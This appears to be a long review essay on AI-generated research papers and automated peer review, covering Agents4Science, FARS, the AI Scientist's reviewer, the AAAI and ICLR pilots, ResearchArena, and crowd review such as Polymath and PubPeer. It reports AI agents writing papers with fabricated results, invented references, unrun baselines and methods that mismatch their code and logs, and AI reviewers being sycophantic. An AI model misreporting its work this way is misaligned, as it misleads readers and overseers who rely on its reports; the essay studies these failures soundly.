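Most venues do not allow an AI system as an author, but Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required one as the first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), written by the organisers, reports that 253 of the 315 submissions were complete. Three language models scored each complete submission from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the models' reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers.

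No human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so nobody knows how many good ones the models screened out. The models had different standards, with GPT-5 giving an average score of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro giving 4.2. On the papers that humans also reviewed, GPT-5 differed from the expert by 0.9 points on average and Gemini by 2.7. Gemini described one paper as groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable ones.

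The conference also asked authors how much of the work AI had done. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. Human involvement may improve papers, but the second figure represents only about seven papers and relies on the authors' own estimates. An automated search flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in about 56% of the submissions. Human reviewers found some papers technically correct but unimaginative.

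### FARS and its volunteer reviewers

In all of these cases, somebody chose which papers to submit. To judge what a research agent usually produces, reviewers also need to see the papers that nobody would have submitted. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), named after the Fully Automated Research System at the company Analemma, provides the best evidence of this kind.

FARS ran in public for 417 hours and produced 166 papers on AI and machine learning, at a cost of about $1,120 each. Its developers gave it nine topics to start from and let it explore others. One group of agents proposed a hypothesis, and others planned the experiments, ran them and wrote the paper. The system dropped weak proposals, but Analemma released all 166 finished papers without human selection, including weak papers and negative results, along with the code and logs.

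The company posted an open call for reviewers on social media. It received 583 applications and selected 88 people, mainly for their expertise in the topics, academic standing and reviewing experience. Most were PhD students, though 72 had already reviewed more than 20 papers. The reviewers chose which papers to review, with a limit of three reviewers per paper. Fifty-five people wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers, and the other 26 papers got no review.

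Everybody knew that an AI system had written the papers, so the review was not blind. The volunteers may have been unusually interested in research agents, and two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the FARS paper. Three-quarters of the reviews involved some help from a language model, mostly for polishing and summarizing. Reviewers chose which papers to review, so the 26 that nobody chose may differ from the rest.

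The reviewers had more material than an ordinary referee, including the code, the experiment logs and the raw output, and their instructions required them to compare the paper's claims with these files. Tang and colleagues reasoned that reviewers can't give an AI-written paper the usual assumption of good faith. But the volunteers were still new to each problem, whereas the graders in a shadow evaluation have already worked on the same question.

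#### Ratings

Reviewers used ICLR's scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. They were told not to mark papers down for being short and to treat a well-tested negative result as a real contribution. Even with these allowances, the average rating was 3.17 and the median was 2. Only 17.7% of the ratings were a 6, and none were higher.

Papers read by more than one person did worse. Sixteen papers reached the threshold with an average of 6, and since nobody gave a higher rating, every reviewer of those papers gave a 6. They include 14 of the 45 papers with one review and 2 of the 95 papers with two or three.

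Two papers receiving only 6s is also about what chance would produce. Reviewers gave a 6 in about 15% of the reviews of those 95 papers, so if the 6s had fallen at random, one or two papers would have received only 6s. Three-quarters of the 95 papers had ratings that were identical or one step apart, so the ratings aren't meaningless. But the two papers with only 6s give little reason to think that reviewers could agree on which FARS papers deserved acceptance.

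Reviewers were more confident when they gave low scores. Their average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 in reviews that gave a 0 and 3.46 in reviews that gave a 6, which fits what Cortes and Lawrence found about human-written papers.

#### Recurring faults

The reviewers scored soundness and contribution lower than the writing. On a scale from 1 to 4, presentation averaged 2.46, soundness 2.15 and contribution 2.00. Contribution also had the strongest correlation with the overall rating (0.74, compared with 0.45 for presentation), so good writing alone does not seem to have persuaded these reviewers.

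Tang and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments into categories. About 93% of the reviews criticised the experiments, including every review that gave a score of 6. The two most common complaints, each in 47% of reviews, were that the paper used too few datasets and that its result might not apply in other settings. Missing ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters) came up in about 32% of reviews, and comparisons with weak alternatives in 30%. The short format explains some of these complaints, but several papers did not have enough evidence even for the one narrow claim they made.

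Reviewers were more positive about the choice of problem, which 48% called well motivated. In 18% of reviews, they praised a detailed analysis of errors or failures.

#### Integrity checks

Reviewers recorded a formal integrity violation in 47 reviews, covering 39 of the 140 papers (28%). Many more described a problem without calling it a violation. These are the most common types:

| Problem | Reviews that describe it | Of these, reviews that record a violation |
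|---|---|---|
| Biased experimental design, such as an unfair comparison | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictory statements or numbers within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Vague or overconfident reasoning | 31 | 4 |
| Invented methods, or methods that differ from the code | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented or misused references | 16 | 13 |

The right-hand column counts all violations in those reviews, so a review that describes two problems may appear twice. Most violations were in papers that the reviewer rated poorly. Reviewers recorded a violation in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0 but in only 2% of those that gave a 6. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that serious integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. Alternatively, reviewers may look harder for problems in papers they already dislike, or may lower their rating when they find a violation.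 The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Reviewers who could inspect the same files did not always find the same faults. One paper, on choosing which layers of a language model should use full attention, received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and only one of the three reviews raised concerns about the paper's integrity.

### How much an acceptance tells a reader

The value of an acceptance depends on the share of submitted drafts that are good, as well as on the reviewers. Suppose a research agent writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 (5%) are good, meaning sound and important. A reviewer accepts 70% of the good drafts and 20% of the rest. That makes 35 good papers and 190 others, so only about 16% of the accepted papers are good.

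The general formula, where *p* is the share of good drafts, *a* is the reviewer's acceptance rate for good drafts and *b* is the acceptance rate for the others, is

share of accepted papers that are good = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If 30% of the drafts were good, 60% of the papers on the same reviewer's list would be good. A referee who served a journal well when most authors wrote slowly and carefully could therefore become a much less reliable guide once large numbers of machine-written drafts arrive, even if the referee judges papers as well as before.

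Requiring more than one acceptance helps, provided that reviewers make their mistakes independently:

| Acceptances required | Good papers accepted, of 50 | Others accepted, of 950 | Share of accepted papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35 | 190 | 16% |
| Two | 24.5 | 38 | 39% |
| Three | 17 | 8 | 69% |

A second reviewer catches four-fifths of the bad papers that fooled the first. But the journal then rejects about half of the good papers, up from 30% with one reviewer, and with three reviewers it rejects about two-thirds. An editor looking for rare good ideas might prefer the longer, less reliable list from a single reviewer, with a further check on everything in it.

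The table is also too optimistic if the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose that 95 of the bad drafts have a flaw that shows up only in the code, so every reviewer who reads just the manuscript accepts them. If each reviewer still accepts 20% of the bad drafts overall, they accept about 11% of the other 855. Two reviewers would then accept about 106 bad papers instead of 38, and the share of accepted papers that are good would rise only from 16% to 19%. The AI Scientist's overlapping test data is such a flaw, and a rerun with separate data would help more than a third review of the manuscript.

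### When nobody knows the number of attempts

Now suppose an agent has never written a good paper. Its developers submit 100 drafts to the same reviewers. One reviewer would accept about 20, and two independent reviewers would both accept about four. The developers could announce the four acceptances without mentioning the other 96 drafts. The announcement would be true, but it would show only that the agent had written many drafts.

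Submitting one draft repeatedly has a similar effect. If each venue uses a single reviewer with a 20% chance of accepting a bad paper, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of getting in somewhere. If each venue uses two such reviewers and both must accept, the chance is still 34%. Some papers have less obvious flaws than others, so the attempts would not be fully independent, but more attempts would still raise the chance of acceptance.

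People have always resubmitted rejected papers and left failed projects unpublished, but the work each paper takes limits how often they can do this. Jeff Clune, who helped develop the AI Scientist, told Scientific American that its workshop paper cost around $140 and took up to 15 hours. At that price, 100 drafts would cost about $14,000.

Analemma could have made FARS look far more impressive by releasing only the 16 papers with an average rating of 6. Every paper would have reached the acceptance threshold, and readers could not have known about the other 150. To interpret an acceptance, a reader needs to know how many drafts the system produced, how people or software chose among them, and how many venues rejected the paper. A machine-checked proof is an exception, because it is equally valid however many times the agent failed before producing it.

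## Review by other AI systems

An automated reviewer can read a paper in minutes, and AAAI's reviews cost less than a dollar each, so an editor could order five for every submission. The benefit of the extra reviews would depend on which problems the reviewer can detect and whether all five reviews miss the same ones.

### How the AI Scientist reviews a paper

The AI Scientist's reviewer, which Yamada and colleagues built on an OpenAI model called o4-mini, works in three steps.

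1. Software extracts the text from the PDF. A prompt tells the model that it is an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue, and supplies the paper and the NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers.
2. The model writes five separate reviews. Each lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper for soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and recommends acceptance or rejection. The prompt is the same every time, so the reviews differ only because the model's output is partly random.
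3. The same model, now instructed to act as an area chair, merges the five reviews into one and makes a decision. This prompt asks it to be critical and cautious and to look for consensus.

The reviewer does not search the literature, run code or see the experiment logs. Yamada and colleagues left out the logs because human referees don't usually see them either, which makes the comparison fair. But it also means the AI Scientist checks its own papers without some of the best evidence it has.

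### What 69% accuracy means

Yamada and colleagues compared the AI reviewer's decisions with ICLR's actual decisions on 1,000 papers submitted between 2017 and 2024. The reviewer's *balanced accuracy* was 69%, compared with 66% for human committees. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

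Ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that match, can be misleading when most papers are rejected. A program that rejected every paper would have matched 65% of these decisions, the same share as the automated reviewer, but its balanced accuracy would have been only 50%.

| | Accepted papers it accepts | Rejected papers it rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |
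| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The figure for human reviewers comes from the NeurIPS experiment with two committees. Yamada and colleagues treated one committee's decisions as correct and counted how often the other matched them. The human reviewers and the model judged different papers from different conferences, so the comparison is inexact, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge. The 2025 papers are a useful check because they appeared after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized the decisions.

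The averages are similar, but the human committees and the automated reviewer tended to make opposite errors. The human committees rejected about half of the papers that their counterpart committees accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted nearly half of the papers that ICLR rejected. This difference matters for a journal that receives many weak machine-written drafts. If only 5% of the drafts deserved acceptance, about 9% of the papers the automated reviewer accepted would be good, compared with 13% for a human committee with the error rates in the table.

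One added instruction can change these tendencies. When Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject papers if it was uncertain, it accepted 18% of the papers that had been rejected, down from 45%, but it also rejected 41% of those that had been accepted, up from 15%. When they told it to accept papers if it was uncertain, it accepted 88% of the rejected papers. The choice of model made as much difference. GPT-4o rejected 88% of the accepted papers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the rejected ones.

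The automated reviewer's verdicts on the AI Scientist's three workshop papers depended on the prompt. With the usual prompt, it rated all three below the standard for a main conference. After the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had also scored highly enough. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because there were only three papers and the threshold was adjustable.

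### Why agreeing with people is not the same as finding errors

Another automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, searches arXiv for related papers, summarizes the most relevant ones and uses the summaries in its review, according to Jiang and Ng's *Tech Overview*. A model rates the paper on seven qualities, such as originality and the soundness of the experiments, and a formula fitted to 150 ICLR 2025 submissions combines the ratings into a score.

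Jiang and Ng tested the scores on 147 other submissions using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two reviewers rank the same papers. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.42 between the tool and one human reviewer and 0.41 between two human reviewers.

Matching a human is an easy standard to meet here, because the humans agreed little with each other. Suppose each person's score combines an opinion all reviewers share with an independent personal one, as in the model of NeurIPS scores. If two people's scores correlate at 0.41, a system that predicted the shared opinion exactly would correlate at about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with either of them. By this measure, the Stanford tool is about as informative as one more referee.

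Jiang and Ng also measured how well a score predicts acceptance, using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. The AUC was 0.75 for the tool and 0.84 for one human reviewer. They note that the human had an advantage because the conference used that reviewer's score in its decision.

None of these figures measure the tool's ability to find errors. If ten out of 100 papers had a serious flaw visible only in the code, human reviewers reading the manuscripts would score those ten as though they were sound. A system that copied the human scores perfectly would miss all ten flaws, while one that caught them would agree with the humans less. The AI Scientist's workshop paper had a flaw of this kind, an overlap between its training and test data. To measure error detection, researchers need papers with known errors.

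### Planted errors and satisfied readers at AAAI

The organisers of the AAAI-26 pilot built such a test. Their GPT-5 system reviewed each paper in five stages covering its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

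In the test reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, a language model planted 783 errors, one at a time, in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Another model then judged whether each review had identified the planted error.

| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
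| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system was clearly better than the single prompt, but the test did not count false alarms. A reviewer that flagged every paragraph would find many planted errors but also waste much of the authors' time.

Some of the planted errors were trivial. Two people examined a sample of 35 and agreed that 22 were serious enough for a reviewer to mention. Correctness errors had the highest share judged valid, six out of seven, so the 76% in that row is probably the most meaningful figure.

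Real errors may also be harder to find than deliberately inserted ones. Changing one passage to insert an error can make it conflict with the rest of the paper, which gives the reviewer a clue. A real mistake in the code can produce wrong numbers that are consistent throughout the manuscript.

The table also does not show that the system lost some correct criticisms when it combined its findings. The stage that looked specifically for significance errors found 53% of them, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%. An area chair, human or AI, could lose a valid objection in the same way when looking for consensus.

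#### The survey

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, rating each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and paid too much attention to minor problems. In the written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

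Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Responding was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Committee members completed 71% of the questionnaires about AI reviews, while authors completed 65% of those about human reviews, so the two sets of ratings came largely from different groups. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. They may have had a reason unrelated to quality, since only human reviews could recommend rejecting their papers.

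Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 56% said it had not. The reviews may have mostly confirmed what members already thought, or members may not have given them much weight. Every paper in the pilot got an AI review, so there is no comparison group to show what the committee would have decided without one.

### Advice to reviewers at ICLR

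The ICLR 2025 experiment had a comparison group, but it tested a more modest use of AI. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gave human reviewers private advice on their reviews. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered and unprofessional remarks. If a reviewer asked how a method performed on a particular model, for example, the system might point to the table with that result. Reviewers could ignore the advice, and the submitting authors never saw it.

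Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of a conference's 44,831 reviews for a test in which a language model advised reviewers on their reviews. Two copies of the model drafted the advice, and further calls to the model merged the drafts, removed trivial points and formatted the result. Reviewers saw the advice only if it passed automated checks. Advice reached the reviewers for 18,946 of the selected reviews. The rest of the selected reviews either didn't need any or had drafted advice that failed the checks.

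Of the reviewers who received advice, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

That figure is based on 100 pairs, all from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so it can't be applied to everyone who received them. Reviewers who revised their reviews after receiving advice made them about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judging reviews were biased by length. Some of the preference may therefore be for longer reviews.

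Authors' replies were also 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for advice, and the reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. But the conference accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The advice could have changed decisions even though the acceptance rate stayed the same, by helping reviewers reject some bad papers and accept the same number of good ones. It could also have improved the wording of the reviews without affecting anyone's judgement. The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because its designers had told it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. Most of its advice to reviewers was to be more specific.

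Satisfaction, clearer reviews and better decisions are therefore separate outcomes, and neither conference measured whether decisions improved. ICML also gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before its 2026 deadline and surveyed them afterwards. A survey can show whether authors liked the feedback, but not whether the conference accepted better papers. A conference could test this by giving AI reviews to a random half of submissions, then having people check the accepted papers from both halves for serious errors.

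### What reviewers found in the code and logs

Reviewers of machine-written papers can often inspect the agent's files as well as the manuscript. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with an experiment called ResearchArena. They gave brief research guidelines to the coding agents Codex (GPT-5.4), Kimi Code (K2.5) and Claude Code (Opus 4.6). Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117.

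The Stanford reviewer scored all 117 papers from the manuscripts alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code and logs. They compared the results in each paper with the files and looked up its references. Finally, two members of the research team inspected each paper, its files and its reviews.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
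| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. Claude Code's average manuscript score was slightly above the 5.42 that the Stanford reviewer gave to human submissions to ICLR 2025, after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the conference's acceptance rate. But the human inspection found that nearly a third of Claude Code's papers reported results or methods that did not match the files. Some of Kimi Code's papers included results for rival methods that the agent had never run.

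Codex had the fewest integrity problems, partly because it attempted less. It often described its work as a pilot study and planned about six experiments per paper, compared with 13 for Kimi Code. A reviewer who checked only whether the numbers matched the logs would approve most of Codex's papers, even though 41% had too little evidence to support a useful conclusion.

The mismatches are stronger evidence than the drop in scores, because anyone with the files can check whether a number in a paper appears in the logs. The drop is harder to interpret because access to the files was not the only change. The second set of reviewers also used different models and instructions, and a third of their reviews came from the same agent that had written the paper. They didn't review any human-written papers, which might have lost points too if someone had compared them with their code.

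Zhang and colleagues also tested the Stanford reviewer on 200 human-written ICLR papers, half of them accepted. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher on average than the rejected ones, but the Stanford reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. If its scores follow a roughly normal distribution, that gap implies an AUC of about 0.60, below the 0.75 that Jiang and Ng reported. The two teams used different papers and may have used different versions of the tool.

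The tool gives most papers similar scores, so its averages can be misleading. Its average of 5.06 for FARS papers looks generous next to the 3.17 from the human volunteers who could inspect the FARS code, but only one of the 102 FARS papers it scored reached 6, and their average was below the 5.34 it gave to rejected human papers. Its scores may still help to rank groups of papers, but an average close to that of human submissions doesn't show that the research is equally good.

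### Polished writing and confident claims

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that language models given a simple prompt tend to write overly positive, generic feedback. Developers have tried to correct this by training models on expert reviews or by dividing the work among several agents.

Raising the acceptance threshold would be a fairly easy way to correct leniency towards all papers, but a preference for machine-written papers is much harder to correct. Zhang and colleagues read the Stanford reviewer's output and found that it rewarded polished framing and ideas that sounded plausible but would not work. They saw the same tendency in the scores. Codex and Kimi Code got higher manuscript scores on topics that require graphics processors, such as computer vision, than on topics such as operating systems. Reviewers with access to the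 files scored the papers on graphics-processor topics slightly lower than the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more convincing papers in popular fields even when the experiments are harder to run correctly.

Alternatively, the tool may score computer vision papers higher because they look more like the machine-learning conference papers that Jiang and Ng used to fit its scoring formula. Jiang and Ng expect the formula to be less accurate in other fields. A better test would give a reviewer the same results in several versions, some written by people and some by AI, with confident or cautious wording. Any difference in the scores would then come from the writing.

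A reviewer can also give too much weight to confidence after it has written its review. It may withdraw an objection because the author sounds sure, which defeats the purpose of raising it. Jiang and Ng mention the ReviewerToo project, whose developers found that AI reviewers risked being sycophantic when authors replied to criticism.

These biases complicate Yamada and colleagues' claim that the AI Scientist's papers improved steadily with newer language models, a trend they expect to continue. They measured quality by the automated reviewer's score. Newer models probably run better experiments, but they also write better, and a reviewer that sees only the manuscript may not be able to tell these improvements apart. Having people inspect the code behind a sample of papers from older and newer models would help separate the two.

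Fabricated and deliberately manipulated papers have also deceived automated reviewers. The AAAI organisers kept their exact prompts secret to make manipulation harder.

### Why five reviews may count as fewer than two

How much correlated errors reduce the value of extra reviews depends on the size of the panel and the strength of the correlation.

Let a reviewer's error be the difference between the score that the reviewer gives a paper and the score that the paper deserves. Suppose that there are *n* reviewers, that their errors all have the same variance *s*², and that the average correlation between two reviewers' errors is *r*. The error in their average score then has variance

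*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If the errors were independent, the average of *m* reviewers would have an error variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With five reviewers and *r* = 0.6, the result is 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Average correlation between errors | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 20 reviewers | Upper limit |
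|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As the panel grows, the number of independent reviewers it is equivalent to approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between reviewers' scores. At a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand reviewers would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The formula applies to averaged scores, so it is only a rough guide when a model merges written reviews, as in the AI Scientist.

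The 0.6 is illustrative, not measured. Researchers can't substitute the correlation between two reviewers' scores for *r*, since good reviewers may agree because they are both right. Measuring *r* requires knowing what the reviewers should have found.

Researchers could estimate the correlation between two automated reviewers' mistakes by planting errors and counting how many both reviewers miss. Suppose each reviewer misses 36% of the errors, as the AAAI system did. The share that both miss will be about 13% if their mistakes are independent and about 27% if the correlation is 0.6.

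The AI Scientist's five reviews probably have highly correlated errors because they come from the same model and prompt. In one test by Yamada and colleagues, balanced accuracy was 72% with one review, 66% with three and 77% with five. The margins of error were about ten percentage points or more, so the results don't show how much the extra reviews helped. Repeated runs can reduce random mistakes but not those that the model makes every time. AAAI ran its system several times on the same papers before the pilot to check whether the output was consistent, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). That test would not reveal a flaw that the system overlooked every time.

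Human panels may also be losing some of their independence. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an analysis that classified 21% of the reviews in one round of ICLR as fully AI-generated. If two referees paste the same paper into the same chatbot, the area chair may mistake their reviews for independent opinions.

### Making reviewers less alike

Giving reviewers different jobs seems to help even when they use the same model. In the AAAI test, each of the five stages was best at finding the type of error it was meant to look for, so the stages did not all miss the same errors. Five general reviews would probably have overlapped more, although the organisers did not test that directly.

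Using models from different companies is an obvious next step, but different scores don't prove that the models overlook different flaws. At Agents4Science, GPT-5 gave much lower scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it might just be stricter and miss the same flaws. ResearchArena could provide better evidence, because Zhang and colleagues released all 351 reviews by the three agents and the results of the human inspection. Other researchers could use them to count how often all three agents missed the same mismatch between a paper and its files.

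Tools can also give reviewers different information. A reviewer that can run code may notice a calculation error that another overlooks, and one that searches the literature may find an earlier paper with the same idea. The AAAI system found 76% of correctness errors, compared with 61% for the single prompt, but it had several extra stages as well as the ability to run code, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the tools.

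The strongest case is for giving reviewers access to the code and logs. One reviewer with these files could catch a false result that twenty others, using any mix of models, had accepted after reading only the manuscript.

Giving AI reviewers access to the files does not remove every error they share. In ResearchArena, the reviewers with the files and the Stanford reviewer both gave papers credit for being honest about negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not count as a strength. And if an agent had invented both the logs and the numbers in the paper, reviewers with the files would find that the two matched, so someone would have to rerun the experiment to catch the fabrication.

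## What open science and crowd-sourced review have shown

An editor can only send a paper to people she has heard of. The reader most likely to notice its flaw may be someone she doesn't know of, such as a retired specialist or a student who has just tried the same experiment. Opening the review to everyone lets such people comment, but no one is assigned to. Mathematicians, biologists, journal editors and a social network have all tried it, with very different results.

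### The Polymath projects

In 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to work in the comments on his blog towards a simpler kind of proof of a theorem in combinatorics. This was the first of the *Polymath* projects, whose guidelines encouraged a rapid exchange of informal ideas, according to *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013). Dozens of people contributed. They had a convincing outline after six weeks, and writing it up took about six months.

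The eighth project began in 2013, after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. Zhang had not tried to make that number as small as possible, and other mathematicians soon began lowering it on a blog. In three months they reached 4,680. James Maynard, working separately, then found a simpler method that gave 600. He joined the project, and together they lowered the number to 246.

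*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) includes several participants' accounts of why they joined. Terence Tao, who led the project, had meant to return to other work but was drawn in because ten minutes of effort could win him the world record, if only briefly. Andrew Sutherland joined because one part of the problem suited his skills and required little knowledge of the rest.

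Tao made this possible as moderator by writing long explanations of Zhang's proof, hosting the discussions and keeping track of the whole argument. The participants split into five groups. When one group improved an estimate, the next used it to calculate a better value, and the last turned that into a smaller gap between primes. People accepted an argument if they could follow it, or a number if they could recompute it, without voting on contributions.

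Contributors made many mistakes in public. Gergely Harcos posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. Although the crowd had produced the proof, somebody still had to read all of it. Emmanuel Kowalski later checked the first paper line by line, recalculated every constant and found one minor error, and the journal's referees found a few more. He thinks a paper of that length could have serious problems if its authors worked separately without a leader like Tao, because possibly none of them would understand all of it.

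Other projects started with as much enthusiasm but stalled when their early ideas ran into obstacles and attention then fell too low to sustain the discussion. A few departures can be enough to stall a project. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021) found that a very active elite did 80% of the work across the projects, and even the eighth project had only a dozen or two active participants. The failed attempts were still useful, since their ideas stayed online and at least one later paper built on them.

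Credit was also a problem because the projects published under a shared pseudonym. Neither Maynard nor Pace Nielsen had a permanent post, and both knew that a hiring or tenure committee might give them little credit for the work.

Mathematicians have also used the Polymath format to check a finding. When a researcher claimed to have solved the P versus NP problem, one of the most famous in computer science, volunteers examined the argument online and largely agreed that its errors were unlikely to be fixable. A claim like that attracts experts without any effort by the organisers, who would have to recruit experts to check a routine paper from a research agent.

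Dividing a project into small tasks can partly make up for its lack of fame. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a later collaboration to determine which simple algebraic laws imply which others. Unlike a typical hard theorem, this problem divided easily into separate questions, one for each implication, and participants could see how formalizing a few of them advanced the project.

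### Criticism on PubPeer

Anyone can comment on a published paper on PubPeer, anonymously if they like, and most people do so because they think something is wrong. No moderator assigns work, and the commenters have no common goal. *How do journals deal with problematic articles* (Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, 2023) classified 17,244 papers by the comments they had received up to January 2020. About 64% had comments alleging manipulated images or data. Altogether, 14,290 papers (83%) had comments about errors or misconduct that might call for action by the journal.

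Papers in prominent journals attract far more of this criticism. The top quarter of journals published 79% of the papers with reported problems but only about 44% of all papers. The life sciences accounted for 57% of the papers with reported problems. Researchers may be more tempted to cheat for a prestigious publication, but papers in these journals also have more readers. The type of evidence probably matters as well, because a reader can see a duplicated image in the paper itself and report it without access to the laboratory's data.

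Papers on obscure topics can also have more problems. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) found higher rates of both comments and retractions for papers on less-studied RNA molecules. It attributes this to reviewers knowing too little about these molecules to judge the papers properly.

#### What journals do about the comments

PubPeer doesn't combine comments into a verdict, so the journal has to decide whether a criticism is right. Only 21.5% of the papers with reported problems had received a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction. The rate varied widely by journal. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had acted on 38% of its papers with reported problems, and *Oncotarget* on 13%.

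Some of the comments were surely mistaken, so journals may have handled the valid ones better than these figures suggest. Others were still waiting for a decision. Retractions came an average of 541 days after a comment. Extrapolating a trend from earlier years, Ortega and Delgado-Quirós estimate that journals will eventually act on 34% of the criticised papers published in 2019.

Crowd review looks better when we start from retracted papers. Dorothy Bishop (2026), in *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, looked at 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. For 58% of them, somebody had commented on PubPeer before the retraction or withdrawal. Ten prolific commenters wrote the first comment on 27% of the papers, so this crowd also depends on a few people.

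Both results can be true, because journals leave most criticised papers unchanged, while most of the highly cited papers they retract had already been criticised. Bishop's figure doesn't prove that the comments caused the retractions, since a journal may have learned of the problem another way.

An accident in 2013 came closer to testing the effect of publicity. Paul Brookes, a biologist, had been running an anonymous blog about suspicious data, mostly images in life-science papers. Legal threats forced him to close it while he still had a collection of unpublished cases. The people who sent him both sets of cases had also written to the journals. Brookes (2014), in *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, compared what happened by the end of that year:

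| | Discussed on the blog | Reported only in private |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 274 | 223 |
| Corrected | 47 (17.2%) | 5 (2.2%) |
| Retracted | 16 (5.8%) | 2 (0.9%) |

Journals were about seven times as likely to act on the papers he had made public. But the papers had not been randomly assigned to be public or private. The private ones were almost three years older on average, and many had reached him later, so journals had less time to investigate. Those differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

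Journals often don't correct or retract papers even when specialists systematically report problems. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* describes 243 problematic papers on a type of brain haemorrhage. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 and retracted 19, about 30% of the papers. Most of these decisions followed directly from the researchers' reports.

### Invited and uninvited reviewers at journals

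Journals can open their review before publication, when comments can still change the paper. The *British Journal of Surgery* tried this in 2015, alongside its usual process. In a survey beforehand, 68% of the reviewers who responded said they would submit their own papers to open review, but only 42% said they would comment on other people's.

*A prospective study on an innovative online forum for peer reviewing* (Almquist, von Allmen and colleagues, 2017) reports on a trial in which a journal emailed about 7,000 registered reviewers every two weeks. Only 59 of them, fewer than 1%, wrote any reviews. Their 100 reviews covered 44 of the 110 papers. Participation fell as the trial went on.

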